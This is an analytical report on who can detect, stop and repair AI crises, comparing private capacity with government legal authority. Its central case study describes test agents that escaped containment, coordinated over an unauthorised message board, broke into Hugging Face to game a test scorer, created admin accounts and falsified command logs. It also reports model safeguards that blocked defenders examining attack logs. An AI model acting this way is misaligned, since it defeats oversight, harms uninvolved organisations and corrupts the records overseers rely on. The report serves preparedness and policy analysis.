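# The roles of business and civil-society leaders in an AI crisis, and how private power meets government authority

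## What an AI crisis is and who can act in one

An AI crisis is an emergency caused or driven by artificial intelligence that threatens serious harm, leaves little time to respond and exceeds what ordinary procedures can handle. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examine three examples: a powerful system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Private firms build and run most of these systems, so they hold most of the means to detect a failure, stop it and repair the damage. Governments have the right to give binding orders, but their officials usually cannot access the model themselves. The engineers who could shut it down usually have no power over anyone outside their company.

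### Incidents, control incidents and crises

Most AI failures do not become crises. In an AI incident, an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, but ordinary procedures such as answering a customer complaint, reversing an update or paying an insurance claim can handle it.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a finer scale, set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). It uses "incident" only for events that have led to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or damage to property. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. A "serious incident" involves a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or something comparably grave. An "AI disaster", the highest level, is a serious incident that disrupts a community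 or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

Crises and disasters overlap, but whether something is a crisis also depends on how much time there is to act and whether existing procedures are enough. If thieves hold a model that could help them make a pathogen, and the authorities have days to get it back, that is a crisis even before anyone has fallen ill. By contrast, years of small errors in an automated benefits system could add up to a serious incident (Perset and Aranda allow for accumulation) without ever calling for an emergency response.

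A control incident is a significant action by a highly capable AI agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without anyone having directed it. Such agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. The definition, which depends on the incident's cause, comes from voluntary practices for organisations that train or test these agents. Three US agencies published the practices on 16 October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document says "super intelligence" where most people would say AI because a recent executive order requires the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

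The last condition matters most. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, for example by planting hidden commands in text that the agent reads ("prompt injection"). Such an event is a cyberattack on a computer system and falls outside the definition. A control incident starts with the AI system itself, for example when an agent contacts outsiders, moves money or operates machinery without permission.

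In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge and found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts how one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, using false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. These events look like control incidents under the American definition, which doesn't require harm, but they are only hazards on the OECD's scale. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the results don't show how often AI products misbehave in ordinary use.

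The point at which an incident becomes a crisis is harder to define. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The October 2026 practices recommend severity scoring, but they are voluntary, and a company's score does not bind a government.

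### A threshold with numbers

California has put figures on the worst outcomes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to one of two results in a single incident:

- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or
- property damaged or lost to a value above $1 billion.

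The harm must also arise from the model doing one of three things: (1) giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or (3) evading the control of its developer or user. The Legislature excluded lawful activity of the federal government, information people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm involving the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

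A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. California's AI safety law sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of such firms at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

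*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI catastrophe on the same order of magnitude as California's, one that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. It notes that this description also fits the most severe tier of China's plan for natural disasters.

The threshold determines which risks a developer must assess and plan for, but it cannot be used to identify when an emergency has begun, because nobody can count the injured or estimate the damage in the first hour. The California Legislature set a much lower bar for the events that developers must report to the state. A loss of control that injures one person qualifies. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring also qualifies if it happens outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic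 risk.

### Two borderline cases

Suppose a widely used model goes down for six days after a faulty update. Hospitals had used it to sort patients' messages, freight companies to plan routes, and banks to screen payments. This is not a control incident, because no agent did anything. It also falls outside SB 53, however large the financial losses, because the model did none of the three things on the list. On the OECD's scale, it is an incident if the malfunction disrupts critical infrastructure, but probably not a serious one for that reason alone, since engineers can reverse an outage. If the outage caused a death in one of the hospitals, the classification would change.

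Whether an outage becomes a crisis depends on the fallbacks. The hospitals can manage with ordinary procedures if they can return to telephones and paper, but if they no longer have the staff for that, the outage becomes a crisis on the second or third day. Dependence on AI then causes the emergency, even though the AI itself is not running. Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response* describes a similar case outside AI, in which a faulty CrowdStrike software update disrupted airlines, banks and retailers around the world without any attacker. An outage could also begin as a response to an AI incident, since Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations which cannot tell how far an incident reaches may resort to an excessive, system-wide suspension.

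In the other case, malicious software spreads through the control systems of several water companies, and its speed and style suggest an AI agent. Investigators have three possible explanations: a criminal group is directing a model, an agent in somebody's test has gone beyond its task, or an outsider has hijacked a legitimate agent by prompt injection. Only the second would be a control incident. Whether the attack meets SB 53's definition also depends on the explanation, because the law covers a cyberattack only if the model involved was a frontier model and either acted without meaningful human oversight or evaded control. The OECD's term covers all three, provided that an AI system was involved and harm has followed.

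The water companies cannot wait to learn the cause, which may take a long time to establish. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. A label that depends on the cause is therefore a poor trigger for emergency action, even if it is useful for the later investigation. The workable rule is to treat the event as a suspected AI crisis once the harm, the shortage of time and the failure of ordinary procedures are clear, and to correct the label later. This will cause some false alarms. The cause still matters to the response because it determines whom to call, such as the police for a criminal group or, for a runaway agent, an operator who may be able to switch it off.

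### Who holds what

The table lists the main actors. The entries describe the usual position, and particular firms and countries differ.

| Actor | What it holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | The models, usage logs, expert staff, the ability to shut off hosted access | Power over other firms' systems; any means of recalling an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public |
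| Cloud providers | The computers that models run on, customer records, the ability to suspend an account | A clear view of what a customer's model is doing |
| Firms that deploy AI | Knowledge of where the model connects to their business; control of its permissions | Access to the model's internals |
| Operators of critical infrastructure | Power, water, hospitals and payment systems, with any manual fallbacks | Control over their AI suppliers |
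| Insurers and investors | Money, contract terms, influence over management | Operational access |
| Philanthropies | Money that they can commit without customers or a legislature | A public mandate |
| Civic organisations, such as charities, unions and community groups | Members, local knowledge, contact with the people at risk | Technical access and, often, funds |
| Local public bodies | Emergency services, shelters, public health staff | Leverage over technology firms |
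| National public bodies | Legal orders, intelligence, police, public funds | Direct access to models and computers |
| International bodies | Shared definitions, channels between governments | In most cases, power to command |

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers anyone would need to stop it. The developer is most likely to notice that something has left its systems. The cloud provider can find and close the account if someone tells it what to look for. A national agency may have to compel both companies to act, and if the computers are in another country, it also needs help from that country's government.

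The same researchers rated how ready governments are for such emergencies, and judged them least ready for tasks that depend on new private infrastructure, such as the AI companies' own systems. They thought existing institutions could partly handle a biological or cyber emergency but were much weaker against a loss of control. This evidence is thin, because the team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, and none more than twice. The team itself calls the results tentative, though their direction is at least what one would expect from the table.

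An AI system's failure can involve people who had no part in building or testing it. An executive of the security firm Mitiga estimates in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that about half of the recent incidents in training and testing reached outside parties, including Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in making this point. But the open-source maintainer in the British test was also an outsider, and kept the malicious code out by refusing it.

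### The phases of an emergency

Emergency managers commonly divide their work into preparation, detection, response and recovery. China's Emergency Response Law uses the same four phases under slightly longer names, and Zhang and colleagues report that the country's cybersecurity standards committee has adopted them for generative AI. The American practices of October 2026 add reporting, which takes place during all four phases.

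Preparation, which includes plans, drills, contracts and legal powers, determines much of what is possible later. Mengesha and colleagues rated a set of capabilities and judged that governments could not use most of them within a scenario's timescale without preparing them in advance. Preparing for the wrong event is also a danger. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

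Somani and colleagues found that detection currently rests on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. Response means stopping the harm. Responders want to shut down and rebuild the affected systems quickly, which can conflict with investigators' need for the logs and the model as they were. The American agencies advise operators to preserve the evidence and to automate part of the shutdown. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a good reason to automate. Where that is true, someone has to set the conditions for stopping a system during preparation.

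Recovery includes restoring services and helping those who suffered losses. For the operator, it also means proving that containment works before agents resume. One suggested check, described in the National Law Review, is to replay the incident against the strengthened controls to see whether they would have caught it.

### Four questions about every actor

At each phase, one can assess an actor's capacity, authority, obligation and legitimacy. An actor has capacity if it has the access, expertise, money and staff to act. It has authority if it has a recognised right to give binding orders. It has an obligation if it must act because of a law, its own promise or a moral argument. It has legitimacy if the public has good reason to accept its decisions. Legitimacy differs from trust, since people may trust an actor without good reason, or distrust one despite having good reason to trust it.

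An invented example without AI shows how far the answers can differ. Contamination shuts down a town's water supply. A brewery owns the only clean tankers, so it can deliver water. The county's emergency director may requisition the tankers and ration the water. The water company must provide a substitute supply because its licence requires one. But the director concealed the first bad test results, so residents have little reason to accept a ration list from that office. They have better reason to trust a list from the doctors at the local clinic, who know which patients need water most urgently, publish their criteria and gain nothing from the outcome. The doctors have no tankers and cannot requisition any, so their list has no effect until the director orders the brewery to follow it.

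## Capacity: who can detect, stop and repair the harm

The brewery in the town without water controls its tankers. It is often harder to say who controls AI, and people who complain that nobody does can mean four different things. The maker may be unable to steer its system. Several companies may each control only a piece of it. Copies that nobody can recall may be circulating. Or governments may hold back because they expect a rival country to carry on. Somebody can usually still act in each case, but who can act and what they can do differ.

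### Four ways to lose control

If training has failed to keep a model within its operators' limits, the developer cannot steer it. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment. The developer can still withdraw the model, which is a cruder measure but doesn't require knowing why the model misbehaved. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer's staff can stop the running copies, close the service to customers and move the weights (the file of trained parameters) into locked storage.

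A company can switch off an AI system only if it knows where the system is running. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing.

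Control can also be split along a supply chain. A company that uses an AI agent may take the model from one firm, rent computers from a second and rely on software from a dozen others. The cloud provider can suspend the company's account, but this stops everything the company runs there, including harmless work. A software vendor can patch the flaw that an attacker is using, but the patch protects only the customers who install it. The operator of a threatened system can isolate it from the network without first finding out who or what is behind the attack, but loses the service for a while. No firm sees the whole chain. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, argues that people may keep formal responsibility for such systems while the practical capacity to understand and interrupt them becomes fragmented.

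A developer can't withdraw a model from people who already have copies of its weights. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can shut it off. People who use an open-weight model download the weights and run them on any computer they choose, so the developer has no account to close, no usage log to search and no way to impose an update. Taking down the download page prevents new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies. If a closed model's weights are stolen, its developer has the same lack of control over the stolen copies.

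Responders who cannot withdraw an open-weight model can still act on the systems around it. A cloud provider can suspend a customer who runs the model on rented computers to carry out an attack, if the provider notices. Software vendors can patch the flaws, and likely targets can isolate their systems. An attacker who owns the hardware can keep trying, but is less likely to succeed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon match the abilities that OpenAI's own agents showed in July. OpenAI mostly sells access to closed models, so it has some commercial interest in this warning. If the prediction is right, though, withdrawing a model will work in a shrinking share of emergencies.

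Competition between countries reduces governments' willingness to act more than their ability. In late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes the long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. Each government still has power over the firms and data centres in its own territory, and for the United States that includes much of the world's computing power for AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, puts the American share at 74.4%, with private companies owning almost 94% of that share.

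The US government has already used this power. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. But such measures don't stop a laboratory in another country. Running a finished model also takes far fewer computers than training one, so the remaining quarter of the world's computing capacity would be more than enough to keep a dangerous model running.

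### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Agents in these tests escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform, to try to cheat on the test. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly confirmed case of AI models carrying out an entire break-in at an uninvolved organisation without human direction.

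The chronology below draws mainly on OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dates for the White House and Congress come from Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) and a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet during training |
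| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity; on-call staff advised that the test run could continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software server, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had detected and contained an attack by AI agents and had told law enforcement |
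| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A third alert led OpenAI to investigate agents on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and began containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| 23 July | OpenAI's teams reported the research models shut down and their weights locked; a White House official said that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation |
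| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the model; outside investigators arrived |
| 31 July | House Democrats asked OpenAI for a briefing |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports |

The intrusion's start date depends on which activity is counted. In a later analysis, Hugging Face dated the hacking to between 9 and 13 July and found that an agent was in the system about two and a half days before the main burst of activity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. OpenAI's dates refer to the compromise of production systems.

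Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its AI-assisted monitoring. Its staff then used other AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Detection was not immediate, since the attackers moved between internal systems over a weekend. The repairs Hugging Face listed included an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the old alert did not.

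The analysis nearly stalled when leading hosted models blocked Hugging Face's requests to examine its logs, a problem nobody had planned for. The models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender examining attack code from an attacker writing it. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Developers cannot recall such a model, and for the same reason no company could refuse it to the defenders. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to vet a model they can run themselves before an incident occurs.

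When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which model had carried it out. It may have been a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed, which its developer could have withdrawn, or an open-weight model, which nobody could withdraw. The company therefore took steps that work in either case, closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials.

OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face break-in almost by accident, while investigating a separate matter. On 19 July, an alert had flagged agents attacking OpenAI's internal infrastructure. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the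 moment OpenAI realised what had happened. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That fairly describes what happened on its own network, but it took evidence from both companies to establish the link to Hugging Face, a week after the attack had ended.

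OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. One team saw the message board in May, but a different team handled the alert of 5 July, and the leaders of that response did not realize that agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI also had better monitoring than it was using, because the testers had left such safeguards out to measure the models' full abilities. When OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

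Hugging Face and OpenAI each contained the incident on their own network. Hugging Face cleared its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. OpenAI then stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and cut the test environment off from the internet. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model. JFrog, the vendor of the software through which the agents had escaped, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the patches.

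It isn't clear how much of the attack Hugging Face's defences stopped. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July but could not establish why, so some agents may have run out of time rather than been stopped by the defences.

These three investigators came from METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents' recorded reasoning about the attack concerned how the test's automatic scorer worked. In a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026)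 estimates that the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity and the unreleased research model for most of the rest.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of some commands, so that the log showed one command while the agent ran another. The cases were small and easy to spot, and the investigators saw no successful change to the master copies. But responders can no longer assume that an agent's log is accurate. There was also too much material for people to read, so the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

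OpenAI set the scope of this outside investigation and excluded its own detection, safeguards and repairs. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the public has to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own account to judge how well the company responded. Hugging Face's disclosure supports that account at a few points.

Governments received information about the attack from others. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement by 16 July, and people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been informed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). A Democratic and a Republican member of the House then proposed a bill under which the Commerce Department would accredit AI auditors and create a post to oversee AI security, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue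 AI incident*, on the site of Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI's description of its initial response lists lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research and the affected companies as partners, but no public agency.

### What governments can do alone

A government can investigate a crime, defend its own networks, warn the public and test the models it can obtain. Most of the other work of detecting, stopping and repairing the harm requires equipment and people it doesn't have. Egan and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear technology, which government laboratories such as Los Alamos developed, and with the early internet, which grew out of military research. They put the planned AI investment of Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft at up to $320 billion for 2025.

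Mengesha and colleagues, whose ratings of government readiness appeared earlier, suggest that runaway agents could be especially hard to handle. In some of their loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them could defeat the whole response. Biological scenarios depended on far fewer such capabilities. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome, containing a deployed model ranked highest, and a government usually needs the developer or the cloud provider to do this. These ratings, like the team's others, are tentative.

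The main American public body with expertise in testing these models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to investigate a single incident, equal to 4% of the center's annual allocation.

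The center lacks stable leadership as well as money. Its director lost the job in April within days of being hired, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its research, so in a crisis other agencies and the public would have no recent published findings from it to consult. In August, Congress began asking why the publishing had stopped.

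The White House has been seeking closer ties with the center. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report that the administration planned to move three senior center officials to the White House, with a White House official citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told AP that center staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps funding. In an emergency, more direct contact between the testers and the president's advisers could save time, but it would do little good if there were too few testers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the center in law and authorise funding for it, which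 might at least make it harder to neglect. As of June, the bill had cleared only a committee.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is more involved in repair. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that the agency had lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration. In the spring, the administration proposed cutting its programmes by $700 million, and Congress has not yet decided on the proposed cut. The magazine is critical of the administration, but it is right that new funds won't bring back lost experience.

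The article appeared in a week when outages hit air traffic, Microsoft's email service and JPMorgan Chase. Officials suspected a common cause. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade problem and said AI was not involved, while the bank blamed a software bug. Only one recent outage had a publicly confirmed link to AI. In that case, an internal communications system at the National Security Agency failed while staff were patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy AI assistance. As this failure shows, patching can itself disrupt systems. Senator Mark Warner pointed out that AI tools can now uncover flaws in a great many systems at once. The rush to fix them all strains systems that weren't designed to be patched so quickly. An understaffed agency is poorly equipped to advise thousands of operators on which patches can wait.

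The UK has gone further, despite having a smaller AI industry. AP puts CAISSI's allocation at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which implies that the British institute receives roughly $80 million a year. The institute runs its own demanding tests, including the July cybersecurity challenge described earlier. OpenAI cited its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol when explaining what the Hugging Face attack meant, so a public body can build expertise that developers take seriously. This expertise helps the British government recognise a dangerous model, but it doesn't let the institute shut one down on an American company's servers.

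### Dependence on the developers' information

Officials can respond only to problems they know about, and the developer is often best placed to detect them. It can choose what to disclose, when, and in what terms. Bad news may drive away customers and invite regulation, so officials should expect some accounts to arrive late or be skewed in the company's favor. The essay in *War on the Rocks* applies this to the July attack, where outside scrutiny began only after OpenAI had detected the problem and described it in its own terms, and relied on data OpenAI supplied. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes from the same case that the US needs better requirements for sharing information.

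The July chronology supports a somewhat different worry, that depending on a developer is risky even when it is candid, because it may not know about the harm. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after making the connection, so the main problem in those weeks was that it did not know, rather than that it hid anything. If an official had telephoned its chief executive on 14 July, an honest answer would have revealed nothing about Hugging Face. A reporting rule might have brought the July server compromise, or even the signals from May, to the government's attention, but only if somebody at OpenAI had recognised them as worth reporting.

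Defenders of a more modest public role can reply that governments can buy the skills they lack. A market for this work exists, since Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and OpenAI's lawyers retained CrowdStrike. In a large emergency, however, governments would be bidding against the companies under investigation for the same few specialists, some of whom would already be working for those companies.

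Governments can also borrow outside experts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that three people from two non-profits, METR and Redwood, produced 91 pages on the July attack in under a month. Egan and colleagues want AI companies and outside experts to help update CISA's instructions for handling incidents. They also point out that companies lack national security expertise, so governments could lend experts to companies too. But outside experts depend on companies for access to evidence. The METR and Redwood team could work only because OpenAI handed over about 1,300 transcripts, and it had to go back twice, once to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data and once to get a fuller set.

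Building expertise takes the longest of these options, as the British example suggests, and a government can lose that expertise quickly, as CISA has found. But it is the only option that gives officials people who already know the systems when an emergency starts.

Officials need evidence as well as the expertise to interpret it. Hugging Face's experience is encouraging, because it worked out most of what had happened to it from its own logs, without the developer's help. It could do this because it employs AI engineers and has powerful computers, but a water company has neither. A public team with forensic skills and its own vetted model could trace an intrusion at the water company and help repair the damage, without access to any developer's systems. If the attacking agents were running on a developer's servers, the team would still have to persuade or compel someone else to switch them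 off.

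## Authority: what governments may order in an emergency

A public team that traces an attack to a developer's servers can start by asking the developer to switch the agents off, which will often be enough. OpenAI shut down its own agents in July 2026 without a government order, and few companies want a reputation for leaving a dangerous system running. Legal authority matters when a firm refuses, stalls or disputes the danger. It can also help a willing firm, which may fear lawsuits from the customers it cuts off and prefer to act under orders.

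An official has authority over a private firm only if a law grants it. The law must specify who may act, in what circumstances, what they may order and what happens to a firm that disobeys. It usually lets the firm challenge the order. The county director in the town without water could requisition the brewery's tankers because a statute allowed it. If that statute had covered only floods, the brewery could have refused. Voluntary federal guidance and the White House accord of September 2026 give officials no such power, because a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

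### American emergency statutes

Congress has not passed a law for AI emergencies, so officials would have to rely on laws written for wars, sanctions and storms.

| Law | Trigger | What it allows | Speed | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president judges an order necessary or appropriate for national defence | Making firms accept government contracts and put them first; allocating materials, services and facilities | Officials can demand an answer within six hours once a hazard has struck | Courts; Congress, which has to keep renewing the act |
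| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad | Blocking transactions and freezing property in which a foreign country or national has an interest | On signature | Courts; Congress can end the emergency, subject to a veto |
| Stafford Act (disaster declarations) | Usually a governor's request, and the president's finding that federal help is needed | Sending federal money, staff and equipment; no general power over firms | Hours to days | Mostly left to the president |
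| State emergency laws | A governor declares a disaster, which can often be man-made | Depending on the state, suspending regulations, restricting movement or commandeering property | On declaration | State courts and, in many states, the legislature |

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the broadest of the federal laws and the easiest to overrate. Its definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so an attack on water companies would qualify. The president could make a cloud provider run the investigators' work before that of its paying customers. He could also make a security firm put a government contract first. That would help with the shortage of specialists, because the government would no longer have to outbid the companies under investigation.

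It is much less clear that Title I lets the president order a firm to stop doing something. A government lawyer could argue that the power to "allocate" facilities includes taking computers away from a dangerous model, but that would be a new use of a law about supply. The law's penalties for a wilful violation are also dated, at up to $10,000 in fines or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, though the prison term might deter its executives.

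The original 1950 act also gave the government power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The Defense Production Act's trigger does little to restrain a president. President Trump invoked the act for munitions in June 2026. He invoked it again in October for petrol and diesel, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports. A House bill, which a committee approved 41–0 in April, would tighten the trigger. The president could use Title I only in a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency that the government had formally declared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House Rules Committee (2026) also posted a proposed amendment that would limit control over the civilian distribution of any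 material to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. Neither change would hamper the response to an AI crisis much, because a president can declare a national emergency with a signature.

The Defense Production Act's expiry date is a more immediate problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that Congress had already moved it from January to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) then moved it to 11 December. The House took up the Senate's version on 1 September, according to the Congressional Record (2026), and Trump signed the bill the next day, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). On 30 November, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that lawmakers still had not agreed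 on a plan for the next funding bill, the obvious place to include another extension. Most of the act's powers also lapsed in October and November 2025, so another lapse would not be unusual.

A few provisions never expire. One protects firms from damages when they comply with an order under the act. Another lets the government form voluntary agreements with competing companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. Rival AI developers could use such an agreement to share details of a dangerous agent and coordinate a shutdown, but they would need to set it up in advance. According to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, when Trump invoked this provision for munitions, a Pentagon official said he had been working on an agreement since about the previous September.

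The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the main legal basis for American sanctions. It comes closest to a power to stop something at once, if the threat is foreign. If a foreign group stole a model and ran it on rented American computers, the president could forbid every American company to deal with the group, and the cloud provider would have to close its account. The act would fit much less well if an AI agent escaped from a Californian laboratory. If investigators couldn't tell whether the threat was foreign or domestic, the president would have to declare a foreign threat to use the act, before anyone had established that there was one.

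IEEPA has limits even when the threat is foreign. It exempts the exchange of "informational materials", and a developer could argue that this exemption covers published model weights. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, so presidents can't assume that the courts will read its general wording broadly. Detailed rules also take longer to produce than orders. In January 2021 Trump used the act to order the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers, and the department published its proposal three years later.

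A law written for another purpose can remove an AI model from use. In 2026, export controls took two Anthropic models offline for several weeks. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so a developer can comply with them and still run the model for its own staff.

Disaster declarations under the Stafford Act mostly pay for help. If the six-day outage described earlier left hospitals unable to sort patients' messages, a declaration would let the president send medical staff and equipment but not order the developer to restore the service. The act's "major disaster" category, which unlocks the most aid, covers natural catastrophes, as well as fires, floods and explosions from any cause. A software failure would more likely count as an "emergency", for which federal spending is capped at $5 million unless the president decides more is needed.

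Governors can have more drastic powers than the president. California's Emergency Services Act lists cyberterrorism among the conditions that can justify a state of emergency, and during one the governor may commandeer private property if the state pays for it. As written, that power might extend to a data centre. No governor has tried to use it on an AI company, and a judge might well doubt that the power to use property for relief work includes shutting down a business.

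### Cutting the power

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut off the electricity fast enough for this to work as a last resort. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. Even then, backup generators could keep the system going. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running.

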